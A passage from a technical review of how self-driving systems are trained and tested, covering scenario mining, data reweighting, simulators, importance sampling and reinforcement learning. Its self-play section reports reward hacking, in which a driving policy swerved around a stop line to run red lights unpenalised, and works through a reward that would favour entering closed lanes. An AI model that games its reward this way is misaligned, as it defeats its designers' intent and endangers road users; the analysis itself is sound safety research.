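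The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a method finds the right objects at the right times. In the 2025 competition, the winning team scored 53.4 and RefProg scored 50.1. RefProg scored 64.8 when given perfect object tracks, so tracking errors explain less than a third of the points it lost. In 2026 the winner scored 38.5 and RefProg 26.3, according to the leaderboard in Deng, Xue and colleagues (2026), *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge*. The winner's lead over RefProg therefore grew from about 3 points to 12. The drop in RefProg's own score suggests that the test or its conditions changed, since search methods are unlikely to have got worse.

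A team led by the car maker Xiaomi came third in the 2026 challenge. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, report that their changes raised the score on a validation set from 22 to 35. More than half of the gain came from better search functions, some of which use a vision-language model to check things that object tracks don't record, such as the road surface or the colour of a traffic light. The team also ran each program on real logs and had the language model repair it if the results looked wrong, for instance if it found nothing.

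This entry was the best at deciding which moments match a query, with a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of matching moments that the search finds and the share of other moments that it correctly rejects. If both rates were 77% and the situation made up 0.03% of driving, only about one in a thousand flagged moments would be a real match. Actual searches may do better, because most driving looks nothing like the query, and a company can make the search stricter if it accepts more misses. But people would probably still have to check the results, as they did at Waymo.

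In the 2025 version of their paper, Davidson and colleagues also judged their approach too slow for real-world use. In *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026) avoid the language model's misreadings by writing each query as a formula in temporal logic. Such formulas can express that one event follows another, but someone has to write them.

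Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, says it has automated the whole process. Its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a system called Meteor that finds a failure, forms a hypothesis about the cause, and searches millions of hours of driving for similar clips to test it. In the company's example, the driving model gives too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road. This is a sensible way to tell a real weakness from a one-off, but Mobileye is describing its own product and reports no measured gains.

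### Giving rare clips more weight

The most direct way to use the mined clips is to show them to the network more often (oversampling) or to multiply their loss (reweighting). In the earlier example of 300 rare clips in a million, repeating each one a hundred times, or giving it a weight of 100, raises their share of the training from 0.03% to about 3%.

Oversampling and reweighting are equivalent on average, and *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) points out that weights on types of data can be read as sampling probabilities. But the two methods affect training differently. With 512 examples per batch, oversampling puts about 15 rare clips in each batch. With reweighting, six out of seven batches still contain none, and the one that does changes the network abruptly. Neither method adds new situations, so the network may memorise the 300 clips.

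*RedLight-VLA* (2026) calculates each example's weight from the recorded path, which saves labelling. The spacing of the waypoints gives the car's speed, and changes in speed give its acceleration. Ordinary examples keep a weight of 1, while examples of braking and pulling away get more, up to a limit. The extra weight on pulling away is meant to help models that stop well but then never set off again, like the ones Codevilla and colleagues studied. The method gives no extra weight to a rare scene in which the driver did nothing unusual.

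Bronstein and colleagues measured how oversampling affects driving. They ranked more than five million ten-second scenes by difficulty, divided them into tenths and trained the same planner on different selections. Each selection, except the one in the first row, was a tenth the size of the full dataset. They tested the planners in closed loop on a random sample of scenes.

| Training data | Scenes with a collision | Scenes with any failure | Distance covered, relative to the recorded drive |
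|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% | 82% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78% |
| Gradual shift towards hard scenes | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80% |

The gradual schedule began by drawing equally from each tenth of the examples, ranked by difficulty. By the end of training, about 35% of the examples came from the hardest tenth and about 1% from the easiest. The planner trained this way had around 15% fewer collisions than the one trained on all the data. Bronstein and colleagues also report 14% fewer departures from the route, but that difference could be chance.

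The planner trained on only the hardest tenth had far fewer collisions in difficult scenes. In easy scenes, it did no better than a planner trained on a random tenth, and often did worse, especially at staying on its route and on the road, because easy scenes had become too rare in its training data. Since most driving is easy, a company that oversamples hard scenes should test ordinary driving separately.

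### Fine-tuning on the finds

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on selected data. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the training part of Waymo's long-tail dataset, about 11 hours of driving, and its average rater score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10. Improving one plan in fifty from a 4 to an 8 would raise the average by the same amount. Using more cameras added another 0.08.

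The gain is small and comes from an open-loop test. However, the team ran the experiment to check that the rater score responds sensibly to better models, and didn't try to get the most out of the mined data. They reported no score for ordinary driving, so any loss there is unknown.

Training on very small collections carries more risk. *M4World* (2026) describes fine-tuning a world model, a generator of driving video, on rare objects that often appeared in fewer than five clips. Half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary driving, to keep the model from drifting, but adjusting all its weights on so few clips could still damage its general ability. A driving policy may react differently, but five clips are little data for changing any large network. *RiskStage* (2026) tried mixtures from 0% to 100% generated hard scenes, and policies trained on higher shares of them didn't necessarily drive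 better in closed loop.

### When the recording shows a mistake

Training a network to copy the recorded path is a problem if the search was for mistakes, because the path includes the mistake. Suppose a driver takes over because the car is drifting towards a parked van. A six-second path that starts three seconds before the takeover contains three seconds of drifting and then three seconds of correction, so a network that copies it learns to drift first. Likewise, a network that copied the logs of Waymo's cars driving between cones would learn to enter a closed lane.

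Drivers also take over too late, or when the car's plan is fine. Ren and colleagues therefore made alternatives to the recorded path. Some were the driver's correction, started up to 2.5 seconds earlier, and others were variations on the model's plans. A second network, trained to give lower scores to recorded paths that led up to a takeover, scored the alternatives. If an alternative scored clearly higher than the recorded path in the last six seconds before a takeover, it replaced that path. This happened about a third of the time.

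The team tested the results in closed loop on 587 scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The table shows how many the car passed.

| | Original model | Copying the recordings | Corrected paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 87% | 85% | 93% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61% | 79% | 82% |
| Passing an obstacle with traffic oncoming | 41% | 39% | 51% |
| Junctions | 68% | 74% | 77% |
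| Left turns across traffic | 43% | 64% | 72% |
| All scenes | 71% | 75% | 82% |

Plain copying helped overall but slightly lowered two scores. The losses amount to five cut-in scenes and one obstacle scene, so they could be due to chance. The gain from correcting the paths is more convincing because it also appears in comparison with a model trained on the same clips for just as long.

The comparison is biased against the original model because the test scenes come from takeovers, which over-represent that model's failures. A different model that was no better overall would probably fail in other places and score higher here. The checks cover collisions with vehicles, obstacles and kerbs, so a car that missed its turn might pass, even though navigation was the most common reason for takeovers. Ren and colleagues didn't drive the retrained models through ordinary scenes, so this study can't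 rule out worse driving there either.

For clips without a takeover, people can identify a better path. Waymo's raters scored alternative paths, but Xu and colleagues released those ratings only for the 479 validation clips.

### Mined scenes as tests

Developers can also keep the situations they find as regression tests, which they repeat after every software change to check that old faults haven't returned. For example, a company whose cars had missed a ramp-closure sign could rebuild that ramp in simulation and test each new release on it.

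Test clips and other recordings of the same events must stay out of the training data, or the network can pass by memorizing them. Bronstein and colleagues went further and trained their difficulty model on data collected more than six months before the planner's data. As a collection of old failures grows, it becomes less representative of what cars will encounter, so its pass rate is a poor measure of safety on the road.

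### What mining cannot find

A search by description finds only situations that someone thought to describe and that the software can express. RefProg's functions couldn't handle queries about weather or lighting, for example, and Davidson and colleagues doubt that functions can be added one at a time fast enough. Takeovers partly make up for this, since a driver can react to a situation nobody has described. Mobileye looks for failures that recur and sets aside events that are essentially unrepeatable. This is reasonable for training, but the car then has to handle those events by generalising.

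Even a perfect search can find only what happened while a car was recording. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that driving data consists almost entirely of encounters that ended safely. A log may show a driver braking just in time for a child, but developers have to create the version in which the driver brakes half a second later.

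## Simulation: creating situations that logs do not contain

In a simulator, developers can make a driver brake half a second later and see what happens. The simulator has to compute how other road users would respond and, for an end-to-end policy, what the cameras would show from the car's new position. The four main methods in current simulators are replaying a log, building a world in a game engine, reconstructing a real drive and generating video with a neural network.

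### Replaying a log

Log replay needs only a map and a recorded drive that includes the path of everything that moved. The simulator moves the test car according to its policy, while everything else follows its recorded path. nuPlan's tests with replayed traffic work this way, and they give the planner positions rather than images because the recorded images are correct only from the recording car's position.

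Replayed vehicles don't react to the test car, so if it slows down where the human driver didn't, the recorded car behind runs into it. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four planners in scenes from real drives, once with replayed traffic and once with vehicles that brake when something blocks them. Across 656 pairs of runs, the number with a collision that wasn't the planner's fault fell from 195 with replayed traffic to 9 with braking vehicles. Nearly all the collisions that disappeared were rear-end crashes, and few followed hard braking by the test car. The number with a collision that was the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139. This rise could be due to chance, although the paper's abstract presents it as a finding.

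Replay can also discourage good driving. *Lao Siji* notes that a car that stops correctly at a red light but sets off slightly late can be hit from behind by a replayed car. In that test, a policy that exactly matched the human driver's stop and wait did not score clearly better, partly because the scoring ignored traffic lights.

### Game-engine worlds

For a simulator like CARLA, engineers supply street maps, 3D models of vehicles and people, and traffic scripts. A game engine then calculates how everything moves and renders the camera images. The test car can go anywhere without degrading the images, other vehicles can react to it, and engineers can put cones wherever they like.

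The images still look like a game, so results may not carry over to real cameras. Someone also has to build every object and script every event. *WorkIng* (2026) combines recordings of real highway work zones with work zones in CARLA, but a policy can drive only in the CARLA part. Two planners trained there had nearly equal driving scores on 85 routes, 0.65 and 0.63. One drove more aggressively, and the other, a small version of VAD, committed fewer infractions. An open-loop test couldn't have shown this trade-off, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

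### Scenes rebuilt from real drives

Reconstruction begins with camera images from a real drive, often with lidar data. A common technique is Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a huge number of soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. Software adjusts the position, shape, colour and opacity of each blob until images rendered from the recording car's positions match the real ones. It can then render the scene from nearby positions. Each vehicle has its own set of blobs, so developers can move vehicles or add new ones.

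The three simulators that Gao and colleagues used to test turns all rebuild real drives, but they differ in traffic and scoring. *HUGSIM* (2024) has over 400 scenarios based on more than 70 recordings from four public datasets. Most contain added vehicles, and in a quarter of them one of these vehicles steers towards the test car. Gao and colleagues found that a replay of the human drive scored 0.88 without the added vehicles and 0.15 with them, because it can't avoid them. HUGSIM's overall score therefore depends heavily on how a policy reacts to scripted traffic.

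AlpaSim is an open-source simulator from NVIDIA. In its 2026 competition, the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A run scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least four metres from its route. Otherwise, it earned full marks for covering 80% of the human driver's distance. Odyssey tests longer drives, with 100 routes and explicit navigation instructions, and has a ranking for driving in traffic that doesn't react to the car.

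Reconstructed images get worse away from the recorded path, because the cameras never captured the scene from those positions. Li and colleagues measured the effect by running the object detectors of two driving models on rendered images. The table shows mean average precision (maximum 1). AETHER, the team's own simulator, uses a neural network to clean up the images.

| | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
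| Real images | 0.380 | 0.202 |
| HUGSIM, on the recorded path | 0.241 | 0.111 |
| HUGSIM, 3 metres to the side | 0.197 | 0.068 |
| AETHER, on the recorded path | 0.265 | 0.170 |
| AETHER, 3 metres to the side | 0.242 | 0.149 |

UniAD's detection score fell by more than a third on HUGSIM's rendered images, even when they were rendered from positions the recording car had occupied. A policy that crashes in a rebuilt scene may therefore have crashed because of the rendering. In *RECAST* (2026), changing only how the simulator drew other vehicles changed the same planner's closed-loop results.

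To separate driving mistakes from rendering faults, Li and colleagues trusted the rendered images only while the car was within 3 metres to the side of the recorded path for UniAD, or 2 metres for VAD, with a heading error of at most 10 degrees. With reactive traffic, 64% of the collisions that were a planner's fault happened within these limits. Even within them, detection is only nearly as good as it is on the recorded path, where it is already worse than with real images.

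These limits make it hard to test how a car handles closed lanes. A 12-foot freeway lane is about 3.7 metres wide, so if the recording car passed the roadworks in the open lane, a test car that drove between the cones would soon be outside the trusted area. The simulator could show the test car's approach and its decision to cross into the closed lane, but would be less reliable at showing what the car did next.

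Image quality doesn't explain every failure away from the recorded path. When UniAD started 3 metres to the side in AETHER, its driving score fell from 0.52 to 0.25, although it still detected objects nearly as well. Other parts of its perception may have worsened, or it may have been poor at recovering from an unfamiliar position, as models were in ordinary turns.

### Worlds generated by a neural network

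A driving world model generates the next images with a neural network instead of rendering a stored scene. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one that can supply the camera images in AlpaSim. NVIDIA trained it on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries. A run starts with one real or edited camera image and a text description of conditions such as the weather. The simulator then repeats three steps, about twice a second in NVIDIA's tests:

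1. The driving policy receives the latest images and outputs a path.
2. AlpaSim moves the car and the other road users, and draws the lanes and road users as simple lines and boxes from the car's new position.
3. The world model turns this drawing into realistic video, using the text and its memory of earlier frames.

Some earlier generative simulators couldn't run in real time, according to *WorldOcc* (2026). OmniDreams can, but it needs much more computing power than a reconstruction. NVIDIA used 16 of its GB300 chips to generate up to 105 frames per second with four cameras.

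Errors can build up because each new frame depends on frames that the model generated earlier. NVIDIA measured this with a score for how much a set of videos differs statistically from real ones. The score rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268.4 in the last five. Simulating the approach to a lane closure can take longer than 20 seconds, since a car at 65 miles per hour needs about 55 seconds to travel from a warning sign to a closure a mile ahead. NVIDIA reports that quality can stay decent for minutes, but a test of a closure would depend on small details, such as whether every cone stays in place.

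When the car moves far from the recorded path, OmniDreams produces more realistic video than NVIDIA's own reconstruction software. But realistic video can still be wrong, because a world model may show a clear stretch of road that never existed where a reconstruction would show a blur. A statistical comparison with real videos could easily miss this error, since the false road looks normal.

### The Waymo World Model

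Waymo announced its world model on 6 February 2026 (Bloomberg, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). Waymo (2026) says it adapted the model from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo argues that a simulator trained only on a company's own driving can produce only a limited range of situations. Further training enabled the model to simulate lidar data as well as camera images from Waymo's cars.

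Engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

- Driving inputs send the car along a different path, for example to check whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way.
- Scene layouts change the road, the traffic lights or the behaviour of other road users.
- Written instructions change the time of day or the weather, or describe an entirely new scene.

The model can also turn ordinary dashcam or phone video into the camera and lidar data a Waymo car would have recorded in that place. A more efficient version runs longer scenes, such as a negotiation over who goes first in a narrow lane. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a lion, a car-sized tumbleweed and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

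Another example is a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The announcement came about ten weeks before the incident that led to Waymo's flood recall. The incident shows that a company's cars can handle a situation badly even when the company is able to generate it in simulation. It doesn't show that the simulation was wrong, since Waymo may not have tested the cars' software in simulated floods. The announcement contains no test results, and none of its captions mention roadworks.

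According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, Wayve's world models, GAIA-1 and GAIA-2, give control over the weather, other road users, the car's own motion and the arrangement of its cameras. These controls are similar to the ones Waymo lists. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy has described a learned simulator, trained on recordings from the fleet, that generates the car's camera views in response to its actions. Tesla has far more driving data to train on, while Waymo starts from a model with much broader knowledge of the world. Without a public test of both simulators on the same scenes, it's hard to say which advantage matters more.

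### Editing a scene or searching for a crash

The most direct way to produce a rare event is to edit an ordinary one. With OmniDreams, a developer can add snow by changing the text prompt or put another vehicle in the car's path by moving its box. Unusual objects are harder to add. If someone paints an animal into the opening image but draws no box for it, the model's inputs conflict and the video often contains artefacts. NVIDIA therefore trained a version with some of the boxes missing, which learned to continue an object's movement without one, but this gives the developer less control over where the animal goes.

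A program can also search for traffic behaviour that makes a policy fail. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a network to control the eight vehicles nearest to a simulated autonomous car. The network earned 20 points if the car crashed and nothing otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a network by reward, made no progress. The network learned to cause crashes only when the team removed uneventful time steps, 99.3% of the total, from training.

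Rewarding a simulated driver's network for any crash it causes is a good way to find a planner's weaknesses, but the network may learn to ram the car in a way that nobody could avoid. A crash reveals a planning fault only if a better plan was available, so developers should check whether another planner or a human could have avoided it. Even an avoidable crash doesn't show how often similar crashes would happen on the road.

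### Sampling danger and correcting for it

Importance sampling lets developers simulate dangerous events more often than they occur and still estimate the real crash rate. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a situation $x$ in natural traffic, and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator. After $n$ simulated trips, the estimated crash rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

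where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if trip $i$ ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. A crash in a situation that the simulator produces a thousand times too often counts for one-thousandth of a crash.

Suppose a driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and a policy crashes on 2% of those trips and never on any others. The true rate is two crashes per million trips, so it would take about 50 million trips in natural traffic to see 100 crashes. If the simulator instead puts a dangerous cut-in into half of all trips, 10,000 trips should produce about 5,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. To correct for the extra cut-ins, the developer weights each crash by their natural frequency divided by their simulated frequency, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The weights of 100 crashes add up to 0.02, and dividing by 10,000 trips gives the same rate of two crashes per million, using one five-thousandth as many trips.

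The correction works less well for dangers the developer didn't expect. Suppose the policy also crashes on one in a million ordinary trips, so the true total is about three per million. The simulator's 5,000 ordinary trips would almost certainly include no such crash, and the estimate would stay at about two per million. If they did include one, its weight would be about 2, and the estimate would jump to around 200 per million. An event the simulator never produces can't affect the estimate, however common it is on real roads.

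Feng and colleagues used a neural network to decide when simulated vehicles should make hostile manoeuvres. Most vehicles drove naturally, according to a model based on real traffic data, but at selected moments one of them made a hostile manoeuvre with a probability that the network had learned. In 400-metre tests on a two-lane highway, the crash rate was 3.21 per thousand tests, compared with 1.58 per ten million in natural traffic. The method needed about 91,000 tests to estimate the natural rate to within 30%, instead of 190 million.

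Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the hostile traffic, but the speed-up was smaller because the hostile tests need more crashes. At those rates, 190 million natural tests produce about 30 crashes, while 91,000 hostile tests produce about 290. The hostile tests need more because their weights are unequal, and a few heavily weighted crashes can have a large effect on the total.

The method was about 2,400 times faster than natural traffic at a simulated roundabout. Feng and colleagues also drove a real Lincoln on two test tracks among virtual vehicles, using the open-source driving software Autoware. The weighted results matched those from natural traffic within the precision of the tests. The rate for natural traffic also came from a simulation, however, so if the traffic model contains no roadworks, neither estimate includes crashes at roadworks. For many of Waymo's generated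 scenes, nobody has a reliable value of $P(x)$, so a simulated lion can show that a car reacts badly to lions but can't contribute much to an estimate of crashes per mile.

### Other road users

Reactive traffic solves the worst problem of replay, but its reactions can also be wrong. When Li and colleagues replaced AETHER's traffic with a few simple cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, about half of the runs switched between collision and no collision, compared with only 5% to 6% when runs were repeated unchanged. UniAD's driving score rose from 0.44 to 0.59. The replacement also changed the number of vehicles on the road, so the cars' behaviour doesn't explain the whole difference. Li and colleagues write that nobody has tested whether their own reactive traffic matches real driving.

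Pedestrians are harder to simulate because the simulator has to model when they decide to cross. A simple script makes a pedestrian step out when a car comes within a fixed distance, and in the AETHER tests this happened even when the car was on a parallel road. AETHER instead calculates the probability of stepping out at each moment from the gap in traffic, how long the pedestrian has waited, whether there is a marked crossing and whether the approaching car is giving way. Li and colleagues fitted most of this model to recorded crossings, but they had to assume the effect of a car giving way because their data contained too few examples. Rare events therefore limit the simulator as they limit a driving policy. A model fitted to ordinary crossings may also never produce the odd behaviour that SemanticPlan's developers got from a language model.

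### Training on generated scenes

Generated data can also be used for training. *OpenLongTail* takes real front-camera videos of rare events and generates only the missing side and rear views, so that a policy that uses several cameras can learn from them. Fine-tuning NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 with the generated views raised its average score on 53 long-tail events in AlpaSim from 0.534 to 0.748, close to the 0.764 it reached with real recordings from all cameras.

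Most of that gain probably didn't come from the rare events. Fine-tuning on 10,000 randomly chosen driving clips, without any long-tail clips, appears to have raised the score to 0.716. In work zones, the random clips raised the score from 0.683 to 0.936, and adding the generated long-tail views left it at 0.935. Adding more long-tail videos, from Waymo's dataset, raised the work-zone score slightly to 0.950 but lowered the score at complex junctions. *OpenLongTail* is therefore good evidence that generated views can replace missing camera views, but much weaker evidence that generated rare scenes improve a policy beyond what ordinary driving clips do.

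### Checking a simulator against the road

The best check of a simulator would be to run the same policy on the same route in reality and in simulation, and compare how often it fails. Developers often compare one simulator with another instead. NVIDIA ran four policies on 501 scenes in both OmniDreams and its reconstruction software, and the policies ranked in the same order in both by total collisions and road departures. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* calls this direct evidence that the model is a faithful proxy for the real world. That claim is too strong, because the comparison included no real driving by these policies. The order was also fairly easy to reproduce, since three of the four policies were the same model with one, two or four cameras.

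Results from other simulators agree less well. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, WA-JEPA passed more turns than any other model on HUGSIM but failed most turns on AlpaSim. The scenes and rules differ, but the two results can't both be a good guide to how often the model would complete a turn on a real street. *Lao Siji* reports that four planners with no training in AlpaSim failed at least half of 433 scenes there, and warns that their scores reflect how unfamiliar the simulator is as much as how good the planners are. But training an openpilot model in AlpaSim also raised its overall HUGSIM score from 0.18 to 0.46, so the model learned more than the quirks of one simulator.

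An easier check is whether good real driving gets a good score. *Dash2Sim* (2026) converts dashcam videos of work zones into simulated scenes and scores the path that the real car took. It kept 2,201 of 4,244 scenes for closed-loop driving. Errors in the reconstructed map or scoring rules written for ordinary roads can make a safe drive look like a violation. Without this check, a simulator could penalise a policy for following the cones correctly.

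Companies with driverless fleets can also test a simulator on their own failures. Waymo has recordings of its cars entering closed freeway lanes and presumably still has the software they were running. It could recreate those closures in simulation and have the old software drive through them. If the simulated cars stayed out of the closed lanes, the simulator would be missing whatever caused the real cars to enter them.

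## Reinforcement learning: practising instead of copying

Developers can use a simulator to train a policy as well as to test one. In reinforcement learning, the policy drives in simulation, a program scores what happens, and training makes the decisions that led to good scores more likely. The policy learns from its own mistakes, including the small drifts that are missing from recordings of good driving. It can learn to handle a situation without a human demonstration, but only if the simulator can produce that situation and the score favours the right behaviour in it.

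### Adding a reward to the objective

The reward is the score for each moment. A simple reward adds points for progress along the route and subtracts them for collisions and leaving the road. Suppose a policy turns too wide at a junction and hits the kerb. In training, it drives the turn many times with small random changes in steering. Some runs clear the kerb and score higher, so training raises the probability of the steering that produced them. A second network, the critic, usually predicts how much reward will follow from each situation. Comparing this prediction with the reward that actually followed shows whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

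Many researchers keep an imitation term beside the reward. In a study at Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two like this:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the expected total reward when the policy $\pi$ drives. $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Lu and colleagues set it to 0.92, so a collision ten steps ahead counts 43% as much as an immediate one. The second term is higher when the policy gives a high probability to the actions that humans took in the recordings $D$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this imitation term.

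Without the imitation term, engineers would have to write a reward for every part of normal driving, such as when to change lanes and how fast to pull away. Lu and colleagues used the term, so they needed only two penalties. One grows as the gap to another vehicle shrinks below a metre, and the other does the same for the gap to the edge of the road.

### Waymo's hardest scenes

Lu and colleagues used data from over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. They ranked the scenes with the difficulty model that Bronstein and colleagues built, and trained each policy on the hardest tenth. The policies received the positions of other road users instead of images, and the simulated traffic repeated its recorded movements. The table shows how often each policy collided or left the road.

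| | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation while driving in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Reward and imitation | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined policy failed 38% less often than the better imitation method and 55% less often than behaviour cloning. Across all scenes, it did not improve on the better imitation method. It also covered less distance, so some of the extra safety may have come from driving more slowly. With a small reward for progress, the car travelled much farther with little loss of safety, but a large reward made the results worse.

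The benefit may have been greater than the table shows. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined policy and found that 15 were collisions in which a replayed vehicle hit the car after the car had deviated from the recorded drive. For the better imitation method, 6 of 40 failures were collisions of this kind.

### Self-play

In self-play, copies of the policy also drive the other vehicles, so the traffic reacts to the policy and improves along with it. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple used this method in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians travelling between random points on a map. These simulated road users earned rewards for reaching their goals and keeping to their lanes, and lost points for collisions, harsh acceleration, and running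 red lights or stop signs. The reward weights were randomised, so some drivers were cautious, others were likely to run red lights, and a very small number would drive against the traffic. The training used no recordings of human driving.

One full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). The team estimates a cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, which puts the run at under $8,000. Most of the driving was uneventful, so the software discarded up to 80% of the samples, removing those whose outcome was close to the critic's prediction. This is a practical way to address the problem Liu and Feng describe, in which ordinary examples drown out the learning signal from rare ones.

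On nuPlan, the GIGAFLOW policy scored 93.8 in reacting traffic, compared with 92.1 for the rule-based PDM-Closed. The best learned planner in the 2023 comparison by Dauner and colleagues had scored 72. Those earlier planners therefore seem to have been weak because of how researchers trained them, rather than because they were learned. The policy also transferred to Waymo's data, where it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The team reviewed all the collisions and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

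In one test, which resembled a lane closure, an obstruction blocked all but one lane of a highway and the vehicles had to merge. Those in the furthest lane didn't succeed reliably until the policy had about 90 million kilometres of practice, far more than any company could collect for one manoeuvre on real roads. However, GIGAFLOW represents obstacles as stationary vehicles, so the test shows that the policy could merge when something solid blocked its lane, but not that it would treat a row of cones with 40-metre gaps as a boundary.

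Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report an average of three million kilometres between incidents in simulation, which they compare with the American average of 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The comparison is weak evidence of how the policy would perform on real roads, because every other driver in the test was a copy of the same policy, with its settings adjusted to put safety first, and the policy did not have to interpret camera images.

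### Loopholes and strange conventions

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them. Their networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and received far less training. The better policy scored 23 out of 100 on CARLA's Longest6 routes, compared with 92 for GIGAFLOW.

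One cause was reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The training program subtracted points when a car crossed the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane leading into the junction. The policy sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane, drove round the line and went through the red light without a penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed. Most of the others occurred because the two simulators had different rules for cars already past the line when the light changed.

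The policies also developed their own conventions. In 63 tests, one car approached a junction on the main road while another came from a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the tests the one on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines changed the result only once. Copies of one policy can drive this way indefinitely, but a human driver on the side road would expect the other car to keep going. Sisask and colleagues had left yielding out of the reward partly because they hadn't found a general way to detect it automatically.

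A small amount of human data can reduce this problem. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave their policies one point for reaching a goal and took one away for a collision or for leaving the road. They also trained a behaviour-cloning network on 30 minutes of human driving and penalised the self-play policy for departing from that network's actions. Among replayed human traffic, the policy's at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.7% of scenes. The new policy also took longer to reach its goals, left more room and cut in less often.

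The overall gain was smaller than the drop in collisions suggests. The policy with human data left the road in 1.4% of scenes, compared with 0.6% for the policy without it, and it completed only slightly more scenes without any failure (96.8% compared with 96.7%). The replayed drivers also couldn't respond to odd behaviour, so the tests don't show how confusing real people would have found either policy. *SPACeR* (2025) takes a similar approach with much more human data, using a large model of human driving to supply part of the reward.

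### A plausible reward at a closed lane

Writing a reward is hardest for situations nobody listed in advance. Suppose engineers give a policy one point for every 100 metres along its route and subtract 50 for hitting anything or leaving the paved road. During one simulated minute, the car reaches a row of cones that closes its lane. Traffic in the open lane is moving at 10 metres per second, and the closed lane is empty for 600 metres.

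If the car merges and follows the traffic, it covers 600 metres and earns 6 points. If it instead drives between two cones into the closed lane, it can travel at 25 metres per second and reach the end of the empty stretch in 24 seconds. It then returns to the open lane and covers 360 metres in the remaining 36 seconds, for a total of 960 metres, or 9.6 points. A collision loses 50 points, so the extra 3.6 points offset an increase of about 7 percentage points in the chance of a crash. Training therefore favours the closed lane unless driving there adds more risk than that. If the simulated work zone contains no workers, the extra risk may be close to zero.

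The obvious fix is a 100-point penalty for entering a closed lane, but the policy may then learn to park in a live freeway lane instead of merging. A policy that is still learning may merge badly. If it crashes in 15% of its attempts, the crashes lose it an average of 7.5 points per attempt, while merging earns at most 6. Stopping in front of the cones scores zero, which is better, so the policy may never practise merging enough to improve. A penalty for stopping fixes this, but it also penalises the policy for obeying a worker who holds up a stop sign. The 100-point penalty is also wrong when a police officer waves traffic into the closed lane.

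The engineers are now writing exceptions one at a time, which end-to-end learning was supposed to avoid. They also need a simulator that records exactly where each closure begins and ends. If the program checks only whether the car has crossed the line of cones, the policy may learn to drive round the end of it, as the Tartu policy did with the stop line.

The form of the reward can help. *DriveZero* (2026), from the car maker Xiaomi, uses

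$$r = h + (1-d)\Big(g + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_k\Big)$$

Here $h$ is a penalty for serious events, $d$ is 1 if such an event ends the run and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is a bonus for reaching the goal. The six values $q_k$ lie between 0 and 1 and measure safety, obedience to rules and comfort. Because the formula multiplies them, a car that scores zero on one gets nothing for the other five, so it can't make up for breaking a rule by driving smoothly. If one of the six measured whether the car was in a closed lane, a car driving between the cones would earn nothing at each step. But the car could still earn the goal bonus. A rule that isn't among the six has no effect.

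An imitation term would also discourage the shortcut, because human drivers rarely take it. But Lu and colleagues point out that the reward dominates where human examples are scarce. At an unusual closure, the policy may have few demonstrations to copy and a reward whose designers did not anticipate that closure.

### Training with cameras

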